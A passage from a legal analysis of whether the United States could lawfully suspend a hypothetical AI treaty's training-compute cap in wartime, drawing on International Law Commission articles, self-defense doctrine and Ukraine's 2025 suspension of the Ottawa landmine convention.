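None of these categories fits well. The deployment limit fits the first one better when the safety evaluation covers targeting or nuclear launch, because those checks regulate how a country fights.

The list is only indicative, so a treaty's omission from it does not prove that the treaty lapses. Even a listed treaty is only presumed to continue, and the other side can rebut that presumption. In a July 2011 draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2011) called these presumptions "weak and rebuttable," but the final text omits "weak."

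The same draft contained an American opinion that would help the Department considerably. In 1963 the Defense Department's general counsel thought that the new treaty banning most nuclear tests did not prohibit using nuclear weapons in a war, and said the State Department's legal adviser agreed. He cited *Karnuth* for the rule that war may suspend or annul treaties between enemies, and wrote that treaties that outlaw a weapon in wartime normally say so to avoid that rule. The test ban contained no such language, so he presumed that it did not prohibit wartime use.

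The Commission left this opinion out of its final commentary. The opinion came from the department that would have used the weapons, and it concerned a different activity from the one the treaty mainly regulated. A ban on testing could continue during a war even if it does not prohibit the use of existing bombs. Similarly, the opinion is better support for letting the army use a model it already has than for letting it train a new one. But it shows how American officials once interpreted an arms treaty's silence, and negotiators of an AI treaty could easily find the opinion.

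### What the United States would have to do to suspend the cap

Even if the judge concluded that the United States could suspend the cap, Article 9 would require the government to first notify the other parties or the official who keeps the treaty's records. Caflisch explains that without notice the treaty continues to apply. A classified order from the President might satisfy an American court, but it would not suspend the cap under these rules.

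Any other party, including a neutral one, could then object within a reasonable time. The countries would have to seek a peaceful settlement, and the Commission says the issue stays open until they reach one. But an objection might not stop the training run, which could finish before a government had time to object.

The United States could also lose its right to suspend the treaty. Article 12 takes the right away from a country that, knowing the facts, agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it accepts this. If the President announced in the first week of the war that the United States would keep observing the cap, the neutral parties could cite the announcement if the Department tried to suspend the treaty in the second month. The Commission encourages governments not to commit themselves until the war's effects on the treaty are reasonably clear.

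Article 11 sets the conditions for keeping part of a treaty in force. The United States proposed one of them, that the result must not be unjust, for the Vienna Convention in the 1960s. An American delegate worried that a country might drop some provisions and hold its partners to the rest. China could raise the same objection if Washington expelled all inspectors and still demanded that China observe the cap.

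### Self-defense and aggression

The government's best argument under the articles would probably rest on Article 14, which lets a country that is lawfully defending itself suspend a treaty "insofar as" the treaty is incompatible with its defense. If China had attacked first, the Department could argue it needed the larger model to repel the attack.

Under Article 14, a country may suspend a treaty but not end it, so the cap would return when the need for defense ended. The words "insofar as" also suggest that the government could exempt military training runs from the cap, but not a company training a model for advertisers. The Commission explains that self-defense does not override provisions designed to apply in armed conflict, so Article 14 would not help the Department if the judge had already found that the parties meant the cap to bind armies at war.

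Neutral parties create another difficulty, because the Commission wrote the article mainly for treaties between a victim and its attacker. It did not rule out suspending a treaty with other countries but thought such cases were perhaps less likely. Suspending the treaty toward China alone would be useless, so the Department would have to rely on this less likely case from the start.

In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered whether environmental treaties impose "obligations of total restraint during military conflict." It did not believe that those treaties could have been meant to take away a country's right to defend itself, although a country must still consider the environment when deciding what force is necessary and proportionate. A government lawyer would make the same argument about the training cap. Opponents could answer that the model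 treaty deliberately covers armies, which environmental treaties restrict only incidentally.

China might also claim to be acting in self-defense, perhaps because it believed an American data center was about to produce an uncontrollable AI. Under Article 15, a country that commits aggression may not suspend or leave a treaty because of the resulting war if doing so would benefit it. Permission to train models five or fifty times larger than the cap allows would clearly be a benefit.

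The difficulty is deciding who the aggressor is. The Commission leaves this to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a decision. It describes the position before the Council decides as "limbo," which in a war between those two countries would probably last until peace was made. Until then, an American judge would almost certainly refuse to rule that the United States had started the war unlawfully.

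In MIRI's draft, the parties promise not to treat certain strikes as aggression. This promise could affect how they respond to a strike, but it could not bind the Security Council, because the United Nations Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it.

### Ukraine's suspension of the landmine convention

Ukraine's war with Russia has recently tested whether a country can suspend an arms treaty while it is fighting. Ukraine ratified the 1997 landmine convention in 2005. Russia never joined it and has used landmines extensively in Ukraine.

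On June 29, 2025, Ukraine's president signed a decree to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention. This made Ukraine the first country to refuse the convention's obligations during an ongoing armed conflict, according to *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the US Military Academy. The foreign ministry said the convention had limited Ukraine's ability to defend itself, according to a report the same day by Petrenko (2025), *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*. But a withdrawal could not take effect until the war was over, which is probably why Ukraine turned to suspension. In parliament, 299 deputies voted to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression stopped completely, according to Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*.

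The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces the one-sentence notice in full. The notice says that Ukraine is acting under the Vienna Convention but does not identify a provision. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), the Ukrainian law relies on Article 62, the modern version of the changed-circumstances doctrine that Roosevelt used to suspend the load line convention in 1941.

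The draft law's explanatory note began with the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine said it had relied on this promise when it joined the landmine convention and could not have foreseen a war with Russia. It argued that the invasion had removed an essential basis of its consent.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues against this. The organization campaigns against landmines, so it is hardly neutral, but its main argument is convincing. The convention bans mines "under any circumstances" and delays withdrawal during an armed conflict. A country that accepts those terms must expect that it may have to obey them in a war, even one it cannot foresee. The convention was written for events like the invasion, so the invasion did not change the circumstances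 on which the convention was based.

The organization also argues, less persuasively, that Article 62 does not apply to war at all, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention does not cover the outbreak of hostilities. Article 73 leaves the effects of hostilities to other rules of international law without specifying them, and the International Law Commission's Article 18 preserves changed circumstances as a possible ground for suspending a treaty during an armed conflict. Ukraine could have argued changed circumstances outside the Vienna Convention, but it would still have faced the foreseeability problem.

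Other parties took nearly three months to object formally. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland did so on October 17, 2025, followed by Norway on October 20 and Colombia on December 4, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) on a meeting of the parties in Geneva. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. The Swiss government reasoned that the convention provides for withdrawal but not for suspension, according to the Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention*.

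On December 5 the meeting affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation." It called on Ukraine, "as a State Party," to keep working within the convention. *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, describes the negotiations as difficult. The charity had warned that accepting Ukraine's suspension would open a "back door" for countries to set aside their obligations in wartime.

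In December 2026, Ukraine still said that it had suspended the Ottawa Convention for the duration of the war, while Canada, the United Nations and legal experts maintained that it could not do so, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

The American government would have a better legal case for suspending the model treaty than Ukraine had for suspending the landmine convention. Unlike the landmine convention, the model treaty does not say that its training cap applies "under any circumstances," and it has no clause that keeps a party in the treaty during a war. The parties to the landmine convention based their answer to Ukraine on that convention, and they did not say that a country can never suspend an arms treaty.

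The timing is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that neutral parties would protect the cap. The first formal objections came 88 days after the United Nations circulated Ukraine's notice. In 88 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at the rate assumed earlier could perform

88 × 86,400 seconds × (4 × 10^19) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is 300 times the cap. Neutral governments would have to prepare their objections before a war began if they wanted to influence the first training runs.

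Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all near Russia, were at peace, so they could leave the landmine convention in the ordinary way. All five had left by February 20, 2026. The Geneva meeting expressed regret but accepted that the convention gave them the right to leave. Governments that expected a war could likewise leave an AI treaty while still at peace. A clause that keeps parties bound once fighting starts would make the cap stronger during a war, but it would also give a government that fears war a reason to leave beforehand.

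### A war with a country outside the treaty

Suppose Russia had never joined the model treaty, and the United States was at war with Russia instead of China. The older American cases would then be little help to the Department of Defense, because they concern treaties between enemies, and the United States would be at peace with every other party to this one. Chinese inspectors in Virginia would not be enemy agents, though the government might worry that they would tell Russia what they saw. Inspections in China could also continue, so the government could not argue that compliance with the cap could no longer be verified.

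The Department would need another reason to exceed the cap, because it could not accuse Russia of breaking a treaty that Russia never signed. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* makes the same point about Russia's use of landmines, which is not a material breach of the landmine convention because Russia is not a party to it.

Changed circumstances would be a weak argument, because the United States knew when it accepted the cap that Russia had stayed out and was free to train larger models. Ukraine could at least point to a Russian promise not to attack. The Department's position would improve if the negotiating record showed that every party had assumed Russia could not obtain enough chips to matter, and that assumption had turned out to be wrong.

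Self-defense would be a stronger argument for exceeding the cap in a war with Russia than in a war with China. China is bound by the same limit as the United States, so if it complies, the cap restrains both armies. Russia would not be bound, and could train a model fifty times larger than any new model the United States was allowed to build. The military need to exceed the cap might therefore be greatest in a war with a country outside the treaty, where the rules about treaties between enemies do not apply.

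It is uncertain whether international law allows a country to suspend a treaty in self-defense. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* argues that a country can leave or suspend a treaty only on the grounds in the Vienna Convention, which do not include self-defense. It cites the International Court of Justice's ruling in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. The International Law Commission's Article 14 would allow such a suspension, and the Commission wrote it specifically for armed conflict, which the Vienna Convention does not address. But Article 14 is not binding, and the Commission expected few countries to use it against parties that had not attacked them.

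Another risk of suspending the cap while the United States and China are at peace is that China might decide to train models above the limit too. This risk is smaller when the two main AI powers are already fighting each other. A careful President could instead ask the other parties for a temporary exception. Under the Commission's Article 8, countries can still agree to modify a treaty during an armed conflict. The parties could allow a fixed number of military training runs, keep inspectors at the data centers and bar commercial use of the models. China would have reason to consider this, since the United States might otherwise suspend the cap without any conditions.
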